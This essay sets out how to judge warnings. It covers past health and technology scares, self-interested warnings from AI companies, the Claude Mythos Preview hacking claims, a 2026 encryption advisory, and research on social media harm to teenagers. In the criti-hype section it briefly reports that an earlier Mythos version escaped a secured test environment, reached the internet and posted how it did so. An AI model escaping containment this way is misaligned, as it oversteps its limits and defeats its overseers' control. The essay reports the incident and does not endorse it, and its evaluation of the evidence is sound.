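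The most famous warning of the period, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), doesn't fit the pattern. The book turned the public against the pesticide DDT. Carson had scientific training but was writing as a journalist, and her warning was not isolated, since it appeared soon after the cranberry scare and the discovery that the drug thalidomide was deforming babies.

The features have had little testing. According to the grant summary on Grantome, the study planned to judge old cases with hindsight and then search them for hallmarks of truth. A search through 31 cases will probably find some feature that separates true alarms from false ones, and only new cases can show whether that was luck. The cases discussed so far are a poor test because nobody chose them at random, and they fit Mazur's rule only in part. Scientists were right to warn about leaded petrol, and a campaign group exaggerated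 the danger of Alar. But a soil scientist forecast that Germany's great forests would die within five years. He did so in a news magazine, not a research report, so Mazur's rule may still hold, though few of the magazine's readers would have noticed the difference.

### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

In their book *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, and R. P. Eddy looked for the traits of neglected experts who turn out to be right. They call such people Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke describes some of the book's cases, including a marine scientist who warned that the New Orleans levees could not withstand a storm like Hurricane Katrina and a Boston accountant who warned that Bernard Madoff's investment fund would collapse.

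Clarke and Eddy developed what they call the Cassandra coefficient from these cases. An analyst looks at the warning, the person giving it, the officials who would have to act and the critics who reject it. According to *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (Garber, 2017), there are 24 factors, and Clarke and Eddy leave the analyst to judge how to combine them. One factor is that the event has never happened before, which makes officials disbelieve it. Others are that nobody is clearly responsible for dealing with it, that officials have too much else on their agenda, that they lack the expertise to follow the evidence, and that the expert has an off-putting personality.

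Most of these factors explain why officials ignore a warning. They are little help in judging whether it is true, because officials with a crowded agenda ignore false warnings too. An off-putting personality would be evidence for a warning only if people with true warnings were more often unpleasant than people with false ones. Other factors, such as whether the expert has a proven technical record and argues from data, look more useful.

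Clarke also thinks that genuine Cassandras welcome scrutiny. According to MIT News, he told an audience at MIT that they repeatedly describe asking other experts to prove them wrong and finding that nobody could. But Robert Kehoe made the same offer on behalf of leaded petrol in 1925, and for decades nobody could prove him wrong either, partly because the industry paid for nearly all the research. Inviting others to check a claim is of little use unless they have the means to do so.

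The larger problem is how Clarke and Eddy chose their cases. Suppose 1,000 analysts each warn that a different company will fail, and ten of the companies do. Anyone who interviews only those ten analysts will find confident experts whom nobody heeded, but the other 990 may have been just as confident and careful. A reader made a similar point under Clarke's article, saying that he could write a blog for every major city forecasting a severe downturn there and would be right about a few.

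Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who is a professional investor, tried the method on several cases. The book praises an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008, but the blogger says he ignores most such warnings because the correct ones look too much like the mistaken ones. When he applied the coefficient to Madoff, another of the book's examples, it favoured the person giving the warning but scored low on the warning itself and on its critics, so he would have given the case somewhat low priority. He also began analyses of Al Qaeda's plans in the 1990s and of the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide, a joke name for water. His answer to both was "maybe", so the method did not separate the real threat from the false one. This was one reader's informal trial, and he admits that the book's authors would probably have scored some factors differently, but that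 disagreement is itself a weakness in a test that relies on judgement.

Clarke and Eddy also want a small National Warning Office in the White House to look for threats that no agency is handling. The blogger doubts it would make much difference but thinks it is cheap enough to be worth trying. The office could at least record every warning it received, including those that came to nothing, which would provide the comparison the book lacks.

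### From past panics to AI

People who reject the warning that AI could cause human extinction often argue that others have predicted doom many times and were always wrong, so the people predicting it now are probably wrong too. The web page *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, from If Anyone Builds It, is a reply to this argument. Grady and Castro use a milder version of the argument when they place fears of generative AI in a cycle that has ended harmlessly before.

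Using the record of past alarms to set a starting probability is reasonable, but it is hard to decide which earlier warnings are similar enough to count. No prediction that everyone would die has come true. In Grady and Castro's cases from the creative industries, nearly all the fears faded. Of the health warnings Mazur studied, 58 percent were valid. Either side can choose examples selectively, as someone who fears AI could by listing tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol. AI extinction warnings resemble several of these groups, since they concern a new technology and some come from scientists in the field, but they predict something far worse than any health hazard Mazur studied.

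The count of zero correct extinction predictions is also less informative than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The count would be zero whether the danger had been tiny or large. But if technologies often came close to killing everyone, we should expect to see many lesser catastrophes that killed, say, a tenth of humanity, and we don't. Later research has also shown that particular routes to disaster were wrong, which is evidence against the people who proposed them.

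We can learn more from past warnings by asking which part of each one was wrong. In several of the cases so far, such as Alar and the German forests, the hazard was real but the predicted size or speed was wrong. This is a reason to distrust the dates and death tolls in AI warnings more than the claim that advanced AI could be dangerous. But extinction is a claim about size, so this distrust also applies to the prediction that makes these warnings distinctive.

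Another reply is that people mistake averted threats for false alarms. The 88 cases contain good evidence for this. A 1994 book listed the loss of the ozone layer as an exaggerated fear after governments had already agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Nitrites, which meat producers add to bacon and ham to prevent botulism, are a less familiar example. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form carcinogens called nitrosamines in the body. American regulators rejected a ban because of the risk of botulism, but in 1978 they ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines, and residual nitrite in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level. The American Council on Science and Health still counts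 the episode as an unfounded scare. Nobody has measured how many cancers the change prevented, so the warning may have been exaggerated, but it had a real basis.

The defence that people averted a predicted harm works only where somebody did something that could have stopped it. It doesn't work for the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Better crops did help to prevent famine, but Ehrlich had said that the deaths would come despite any emergency programme begun at that point. People who warn about AI can't claim that every failed prediction was a disaster averted by sensible action.

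Even a long run of failed predictions doesn't bring the probability of the next one down to zero. If 500 similar predictions have all failed, a common rule of thumb puts the chance that the next one comes true at 1 in 502, or about 0.2 percent. If we value 8 billion lives at $10 million each, extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A precaution that cost $10 billion and averted a thousandth of that loss would be worth its cost at any probability of extinction above 0.0125 percent. So someone could accept the argument from past panics and still support the precaution. The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the precaution would avert a thousandth of the loss, because nobody has measured how much any AI precaution would help. A precaution that did nothing wouldn't be justified at any probability.

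The starting probability matters most when direct evidence about AI is weak. Suppose one person starts at 1 percent and another at 30 percent, and both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real. They end up at 9 and 81 percent. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely, they would reach 91 percent and more than 99 percent, so their disagreement about past alarms would hardly matter.

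People can also overstate the direct evidence, such as how much experts agree. Clarke and Eddy included AI among the present-day warnings in their book, and wrote that nearly every expert expected an "intelligence explosion", or rapid self-improvement by AI systems, within seventy years. Bayesian Investor replied that fewer than half did, and suspected that Clarke and Eddy had confused this with the much more common prediction that AI would reach human level.

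## Weighing a warning from someone who gains by it

Much of the direct evidence about dangerous AI comes from the companies that build it. They know their systems better than anyone else, but they also profit when customers and investors believe those systems are powerful. An interested source is a person or body that gains or loses depending on whether people believe a warning. The companies that denied the dangers of leaded petrol were interested sources too, and the same reasoning applies to denials as to warnings.

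Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspected threats are real. A company warns about 90 percent of the real ones. Warnings also bring it publicity, so it warns about 60 percent of the others. That makes 90 correct warnings and 540 false ones, so a warning should raise the probability that a threat is real only from 10 percent to about 14 percent (90 out of 630). The likelihood ratio is 90 percent divided by 60 percent, or 1.5. A company that always warned would have a ratio of 1, and its warnings would not change the probability.

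Now suppose an independent laboratory tests all 630 threats that the company warned about. Its test is positive for 90 percent of the real threats and 10 percent of the others, which gives 81 correct positives and 54 false ones. A threat with both a warning and a positive test is real in 81 of 135 cases, or 60 percent. A positive test has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it is much stronger evidence than the warning.

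This works only if the laboratory's errors are independent of the company's. It also matters who picks the tests. Suppose the company runs ten such tests on a harmless system and publishes only the positive results. If the tests err independently, the chance of at least one false positive is 65 percent. A published positive then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, no better than the company's warning alone.

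The company's silence is more informative than its warnings. It keeps quiet about 10 of the real threats and 360 of the false ones, so a threat it doesn't mention has less than a 3 percent chance of being real.

A warning from a company that gains by it should leave the probability of the threat where it was or raise it a little. It would lower the probability only if the company were more likely to warn about an imaginary threat than a real one, and few motives would make it do so, because a real danger brings at least as much publicity. People often treat a motive to exaggerate as a sign that the claim is false, which is usually a mistake. The laboratory's result also still has a ratio of 9, whatever the company's motive.

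### What a false warning costs

A warning is more credible if its source would have lost something by giving a false one. Suppose a company gains 10 in publicity from a warning and loses 50 if outsiders show that the warning was false. If outsiders would catch a false warning 80 percent of the time, the company loses 30 on average by giving one, so it won't if it thinks ahead. If the claim is hard to check and the chance of exposure is only 5 percent, the company gains 7.5 on average. So a precise claim that outsiders can test next month deserves more weight than a vague one about the next decade.

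Some people lose just as much by giving a warning whether it is true or false. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that Coxon gave little detail and no evidence. Giving up a good job is strong evidence that Coxon believes what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people who are sincerely mistaken also resign.

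The most valuable warnings come from people who stand to lose by giving them. Suppose such a source warns about half of real threats and only 2 percent of false ones. One warning then raises the probability that a threat is real from 10 to 74 percent. The DuPont engineers who found "grossly inadequate" precautions at their partner's lead plant in 1924 stood to lose by saying so.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and withheld the full version because it feared misuse. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some AI researchers called this a wise precaution and others a publicity stunt. From May, OpenAI released increasingly large versions. It released the full model in November, when the harms it feared had not appeared, probably in part because similar models were already available.

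OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a false alarm. OpenAI was predicting what strangers would do with the model, and nobody could test that prediction while the company kept the model to itself. So the sceptics could not have shown in February 2019 that they were right, and OpenAI risked little by being wrong.

The response was also a small burden, since it only delayed a research release by nine months, but it may have prevented very little harm. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release was much use, because other people could easily reproduce the work, but thought it might set a useful precedent.

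### Claude Mythos Preview

Jack Clark, who handled the GPT-2 announcement as OpenAI's policy director, later co-founded Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others so that they could fix their software first.

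Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, "including some in every major operating system and web browser". One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the widely used media library FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and an automated testing tool had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts.

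Withholding the model cost Anthropic some sales, and it promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations. But the free use probably cost Anthropic less than its list price, and the restricted release was also a sales launch, since the partners were among the best customers it could have and were to pay for the model once their credits ran out. Anthropic mainly risked its reputation for accuracy, because it named specific flaws in specific programs, and their maintainers could check.

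The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that if a tool like Claude Mythos became widely available, every criminal, terrorist organisation and country would be able to hack any major infrastructure system. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, replied that the ability wasn't new. Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 previously unknown exploitable flaws, and researchers had reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit 87 percent of the known flaws they gave it. On a standard security benchmark, Mythos Preview had scored 83.1 percent against 66.6 for Opus 4.6, which Newport called solid incremental progress.

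Newport is right that the change was gradual, though the benchmark figures also mean that the model failed about half as often (17 percent of the time instead of 33). He also cited outside researchers, including Philo Groves, who pointed out that the Firefox attack worked only with some common security features switched off and that it built on results from Opus. The count of 181 attacks therefore greatly overstates the danger to an ordinary Firefox user, but it is still a fair way to compare the two models if Opus 4.6 faced the same conditions.

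The evidence that seemed to hurt Anthropic most came from Stanislav Fort, a security researcher who ran eight cheap, openly available models on the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had advertised. All eight found it. Newport also cited a similar report from the head of the AI company Hugging Face, but a reader commented on his article that both reports described the same experiment, so Newport had counted it twice. The reader also quoted a caveat from Fort's company, Aisle. Its researchers had given the models the faulty code directly, often with hints, and they described the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Finding a flaw in a given piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase. Aisle also has its own system for finding flaws, which gives it a reason to argue that the choice of model matters less than the system around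 it.

Newport concluded that we should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies claim until somebody verifies it independently. This is a reasonable rule, and it amounts to giving their claims a likelihood ratio near 1. But he also suggested that Mythos might be best understood as Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few benchmarks, a separate claim that discounting Anthropic's evidence doesn't support.

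Two developers who gain nothing from praising AI companies, and would have been glad to call the whole thing hype, had noticed a change in AI tools generally. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had been so bad that they were funny, and then "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, wrote that he was spending hours a day on such reports. Both men have to read these reports themselves, though neither was speaking of Mythos in particular.

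The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is the closest match to the independent laboratory in the example. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to break through the institute's simulated company network, which was small and weakly defended. Every earlier model had failed the test, so Mythos Preview could easily have failed too. The result supported Anthropic's claim that the model was better at hacking than its predecessors. It gave much less support to Friedman's claim about any major infrastructure system, because those systems have people defending them.

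### The record since April

The institute has since built harder tests. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), its researchers reported that these two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Nobody had planted a way into the network, and its designers had hardened it against attack. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

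OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for hacking, and the institute found that its results supported the rating. The conditions favoured the models, because the researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a mistake in the setup gave the models some extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to attack, and nobody has measured how much harder. Even so, Newport's suspicion that the companies were repackaging old abilities looks much weaker in December than it did in April.

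Counts of real flaws and attacks are less alarming. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 software flaws recorded by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent.

That percentage is less reassuring than it sounds. If 1.4 percent of 100,000 flaws are exploited, that is 1,400 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 at the same rate in 2025. The true increase may be smaller, because some flaws in the records are old ones that attackers already knew about, or larger, because attackers won't exploit some of this year's flaws until next year. Either way, the number of attacks, which is what Friedman's forecast was about, has grown far less than the number of possible attacks.

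VulnCheck also went through Anthropic's public list of the flaws its models have found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), VulnCheck counted 217 that maintainers had fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to them, which means about 4 percent were fixed. Most of the flaws may be too trivial to bother with, in which case Anthropic exaggerated. Or they may be serious and people like Stenberg can't keep up, in which case the danger is greater than the number of fixes suggests. Outsiders could find out by checking how serious a random hundred of the unfixed flaws are.

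Public bodies that don't sell AI have also issued warnings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency used the warning to call for urgent investment in security, so it isn't entirely disinterested. But because it gave a time frame, readers can check the warning at the end of 2028.

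### Criti-hype

The charge against Anthropic is called "criti-hype," a word that Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in 2021 for criticism that takes a technology's hype at face value and makes it frightening. People now also use the word for companies that advertise by warning about their own products. Jones, who writes for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, uses it this way and accuses journalists of repeating the companies' estimates without asking for evidence. His example is an estimate by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everybody in the next ten years or so.

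Criti-hype is a good explanation of why companies publicise warnings. Simon Willison, a software developer who comments on AI, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected the caution to be warranted for Anthropic's model Mythos. Anthropic could have wanted the publicity and still been right about the model.

Mythos Preview showed hacking ability in the institute's tests, and in December two newer models passed a much harder test. Criti-hype therefore accounts for the tone of the warnings about hacking and for some of the numbers, such as the Firefox attacks, but not for the ability itself.

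This objection is stronger against Hubinger's 10 percent estimate. No laboratory can test that figure, and if he is wrong by a factor of ten, nobody will be able to show it for years, so an inflated estimate would carry little risk for him. Because of its source, we should give the number almost no weight and instead judge the arguments behind it, which may still be good.

Anthropic also published unflattering facts about Mythos, including that an earlier version had escaped from a secured test environment, got on to the internet and posted details of how it did so. I would not expect a pure advertiser to volunteer this, because a bank choosing software doesn't usually want a product that breaks out of its restrictions, though Jones would presumably call it boasting.

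Jones calls the risk of rogue AI attacking infrastructure or building biological weapons serious, and says that constant exaggeration makes it harder for the public to recognise that risk. He also suspects that AI companies ask for regulation to raise their rivals' costs. That suspicion is useful because a company can be right about a hazard and still recommend the response that suits it best. For example, evidence from the UK AI Security Institute that a model can hack doesn't help to decide who should be allowed to sell such a model.

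### The encryption warning of December 2026

Outsiders could check at least part of what Anthropic claimed about Mythos, but they can check almost nothing about the warning that followed eight months later. That warning concerned encryption, the mathematics that keeps data secret and lets a website prove that it is genuine. Segal (2026) explains in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that the systems in common use, such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rest on problems that ordinary computers can't solve but a large quantum computer could. Governments and companies are therefore moving to new "post-quantum" methods.

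On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new methods. The company said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems, and it had shown the work to outside cryptographers before publishing it. Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the systems or the companies.

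Many people assumed the two announcements were about the same thing. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's advisory as a response to Anthropic's paper. Elon Musk wrote that "older protocols are no longer secure", and the price of Bitcoin fell. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses had nothing to do with the paper. They are in the older mathematics and don't affect the new standards. The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

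The official descriptions differ in ways that are easy to miss.

| Who | How they describe the threat | What they advise or do |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA and two other US agencies, jointly | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | Industry and government should upgrade "expeditiously" |
| The NSA alone | Together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to sensitive systems | Operators of the most sensitive networks should "immediately accelerate" |
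| Britain's NCSC | "No immediate threat" | Keeps its 2030 deadline for the most important systems |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Will switch their own systems by mid-2027, several years early |

The NSA signed both of the statements in the first two rows, and they are consistent, though Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, took them to mean that the NSA disagreed with the rest of the government. Denying an "immediate and widespread" threat rules out only a threat that is both. It leaves room for a weakness that somebody could use today against a few targets, or one that will matter everywhere in three years. The companies' phrase leaves room for a threat to somebody other than the public, such as an army. Only the British wording rules out any immediate threat.

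The NSA was also addressing people with unusual secrets. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes its warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Suppose a ministry sends a message that must stay secret for ten years, and a foreign state copies it now and can decrypt it in six years. The message is under no immediate threat, but switching to better encryption next year would not protect it.

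In the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), Mark Dalton noticed a strange tension between the phrase "immediately accelerate" and the advisory's six steps, which begin with making an inventory. Any switch to post-quantum cryptography has to start with an inventory, but that is not what one would ask for if the systems were failing that week.

### What the British confirmation adds

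On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms. He expected the threat to remain a matter of national security and said that people should not worry about their bank accounts.

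The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, so how much its confirmation adds depends on whether its own mathematicians worked through the result. If they did, the confirmation is like the independent test in the example, which moved the probability from 14 to 60 percent. They could have done this quickly, since checking a mathematical attack is usually far easier than finding one. If the agency only repeated what the NSA had told it, the confirmation adds almost nothing to the NSA's own statement. Whitehouse's word "valid" suggests that somebody had checked, but he didn't say who. He did settle one public question two days before the companies did, by saying that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's paper.

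Other people's comments on the alert add less than they seem to. Keyfactor's chief security officer told Otto that it was "yet another wake-up call", but vendors who help companies manage their encryption would welcome almost any such alert. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the British prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the risk might be serious, though neither imminent nor pervasive, but the office presumably relied on the NCSC. Comments from experts who urged calm are also weak evidence. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports their view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but outsiders would have seen no evidence on 3 December whether or not it had.

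OpenAI and Anthropic both stood to gain from the warning. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*), and having a secret too dangerous to publish is excellent publicity. But the government spoke first and named no one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, notes that the Financial Times had reported the companies' role two days before they confirmed it. Their statement was also calmer than much of the reaction to it, which would be odd if they were trying to start a scare.

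The companies' actions are better evidence than their words. Moving every system to new encryption years ahead of schedule is expensive, and a company that had made up the weaknesses would have little reason to do it. The companies would have had to switch eventually because of quantum computers, so only the early timing counts as evidence. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made the labs shut down their AI research on cryptography. The NSA breaks foreign codes and would often rather keep a weakness secret, which makes its warning more credible. However, the warning also helped it enforce a 1 January deadline for new purchases.

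Together, this evidence makes it very likely that the weaknesses exist. It is much weaker evidence of how bad they are or how soon anybody could use them. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026). The evidence from behaviour on timing is mixed, since the companies brought their own deadline forward by years and the NCSC did not change its deadline. Both decisions may rest on the same estimate, because a technology company can move faster than a hospital or a water utility.

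The companies could let outsiders check more without giving the method away. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and allow them to talk. If an attack already works in practice against a weakened version of a system, the people who found it can solve a puzzle that outsiders set and publish only the answer. They can also publish a digital fingerprint of their paper now and the paper itself later, which would prove when they wrote it, but the fingerprint would not reassure anybody in the meantime.

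Most organisations can decide what to do without knowing the details. Suppose that switching to post-quantum encryption costs a company $10 million, that exposure of its stored secrets would cost $50 million, and that switching would avert half of that loss. If the company would otherwise never switch, switching is worthwhile when the chance of exposure is above 40 percent. But it will have to switch within a few years anyway because of quantum computers. If switching two years early adds only $1 million, the threshold falls to 4 percent. That threshold applies to the chance that a two-year delay would let somebody exploit the weakness, which is lower than the chance that the weakness exists. Only people who know the secret can estimate the chance of exploitation well.

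This question matters little to most private individuals. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and that anyone who uses reputable services and automatic updates will get the remaining protection without doing anything more.

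## When average harm is small and some people's harm is large

Outsiders can't check the encryption warning because the evidence is secret. The evidence on whether social media harms teenagers is mostly public, but researchers still disagree about it. Many accept roughly the same numbers but disagree about what a small average effect means.

The best-known warning is *The Anxious Generation* (2024), in which the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for a decline in young people's mental health. Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to change whole populations. They conclude that the platforms are not reasonably safe for adolescents in ordinary use. They also think it "highly plausible", though harder to prove, that the spread of social media in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in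 depression and anxiety that followed in many Western countries.

In *The great rewiring* (2024), a review of the book in Nature, the psychologist Candice Odgers wrote that its suggestion that digital technology is causing an epidemic of mental illness "is not supported by science", and that blaming social media might distract people from the real causes. She argues that young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or differently. In 2019, Amy Orben, who described the cycle of technology panics, and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford analysed three large surveys. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing, which they called "too small to warrant policy change".

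Odgers mainly disputes the claim that social media caused most of the increase in depression since 2010. Even if she is right, the platforms could be unsafe for many teenagers now.

### What an average can hide

Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. On one common wellbeing questionnaire, the average score is about 51, the standard deviation is about 7, and a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. An average harm of 0.05 standard deviations on this questionnaire is about a third of a point, which nobody would notice in their own life.

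But very different patterns of harm can produce the same average. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the harmed teenagers are a random selection.

| Pattern of harm | Average change | Teenagers below 41, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on anyone | 0 | 77 |
| Everyone loses 0.05 | −0.05 | 84 |
| One in 20 loses 1, the rest lose nothing | −0.05 | 89 |
| One in 10 loses 1, half gain 0.1, the rest don't change | −0.05 | 96 |

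The last pattern adds almost three times as many cases of probable depression as the even one, though it leaves half the teenagers slightly better off. Telling these patterns apart takes a very large study. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05. They would need about 14,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting the slightly wider spread of scores that would result if one user in 20 were badly harmed.

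The 0.4 percent figure has the same weakness. Suppose half of all teenagers use social media heavily, and one in ten of them loses a full standard deviation of wellbeing as a result. Heavy use would then explain only about a quarter of 1 percent of the variation in wellbeing, because family, school, health and temperament explain so much more. So the 0.4 percent figure is compatible with serious harm to a minority and, because it comes from a correlation, also with no harm at all.

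### Surveys and studies over time

The largest body of evidence is surveys that ask teenagers how long they spend on social media and how they feel. In a British study of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds that Haidt and Rausch cite, those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour. For girls the ratio was 2.65, and about a quarter of the girls spent at least five hours a day.

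If that whole difference were causal, and lighter use did no harm, heavy use would account for about 29 percent of depression among these girls. If only a fifth of the extra risk were causal, heavy use would account for about 6 percent. Nobody can tell from the survey which estimate is closer to the truth, because depression may lead girls to spend more time on their phones, and loneliness or trouble at home may cause both depression and heavy use.

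Sceptics often cite a review of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, who found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and overall wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch rightly reply that this average can hide harms by blending them with benefits such as friendship. The same review found correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. But a researcher who tries enough combinations of outcome, sex and hours of use will find a large association somewhere by chance, so the pattern among girls who use social media heavily is convincing mainly because it has appeared in several separate datasets.

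Following the same people over time helps to show whether social media use or symptoms came first. Among 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy social media use predicted later symptoms of depression and anxiety. In another American dataset, increases in use predicted later depression, while earlier symptoms did not predict later use. This counts against Odgers's explanation, though Haidt and Rausch acknowledge that other studies have found effects in both directions. These findings also don't rule out a third cause. A girl who falls out with her friends might spend more time online that month and become depressed the next.

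These studies are weakest on the historical question. The Happier Lives Institute (2026), a research group that compares ways of improving wellbeing, notes that Americans' higher social media use seems to explain only a small part of the difference in wellbeing between the United States and Britain.

### Staggered roll-outs

Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges that did not have it yet. Symptoms of poor mental health rose by about 0.085 standard deviations on average soon after Facebook arrived. The timing did not depend on which students were becoming unhappy, so this is much better evidence that Facebook caused the rise than a survey would be. But the users were college students, and Facebook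 then had no smartphone app or endless feed of recommended videos. The effect on a 13-year-old today could be larger or smaller.

Other researchers have studied how mental health changed as broadband spread. In Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, it got worse where broadband arrived, mostly among young people and especially among women and girls. Haidt and Rausch found one study that points the other way. In the United States between 2000 and 2008, broadband improved wellbeing and reduced suicides, which the researchers attributed mainly to more jobs and less poverty. Broadband also brings games, streaming and pornography, so these studies can't isolate the effect of social media.

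### Experiments in giving it up

In the most direct tests, researchers ask a random half of the participants to use social media less, or not at all. A 2025 review of 32 such trials, with 5,544 participants, found improvements of 0.19 standard deviations for depression, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.22 for wellbeing. An earlier review of 27 studies by the psychologist Chris Ferguson found an average benefit of only 0.088, with a margin of error that included zero. When other researchers reanalysed his data, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse (−0.175) and longer ones made them feel better (0.156). People may have felt worse at first because of withdrawal, or because they missed their friends.

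Participants in these trials know whether they have given up social media, and many have heard that social media is bad for them, so some of the benefit may come from expecting to feel better. Meta raised this objection to its own 2020 experiment, in which people randomly selected to leave Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta called off further work and, according to internal documents, dismissed the findings as "tainted" by media coverage. It had an obvious motive to dismiss them, but the objection applies to every trial of this kind, including those that Haidt and Rausch rely on.

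Haidt and Rausch estimate from the trials that clinical depression would fall by roughly a third if young adults cut back for two weeks. The arithmetic is correct if everyone gains 0.22 standard deviations. If a random fifth of people gained 1.1 each and the rest gained nothing, the average would be the same, but depression would fall by a little under a fifth. It would fall by more if the people who gained were mostly those who were already depressed. The estimate therefore depends on who benefits, which can't be determined from an average. Researchers in one trial did focus on a vulnerable group, asking distressed people aged 17 to 25 to keep to one hour a day for three weeks. Their depression and anxiety fell compared with a control group's. The trial had only 220 participants, and almost none were young enough for a minimum age of 16 to affect them.

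The trials may also understate the harm, because a person who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay. In a study led by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn, American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked about a month in which most other students on campus would quit too, the students were, on average, willing to pay for it to happen.

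### Who gets hurt

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded that the link between social media and health probably varies substantially from person to person. Children and Screens, a research organisation, lists girls, poorer and marginalised young people, and those who already have mental health problems as more susceptible. Age may matter too. In a study that Haidt and Rausch cite, the association between social media use and poor mental health was strongest at 11 to 13 for girls and at 14 to 15 for boys.

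The same platform can help some users and harm others. In one of Meta's internal surveys, about a third of teenage girls said Instagram made their body image problems worse, and 22 percent said it made them better. In a Pew Research Center survey of American teenagers, 25 percent of the girls said social media harmed their mental health, while 74 percent of all the teenagers said it made them feel more connected to their friends' lives.

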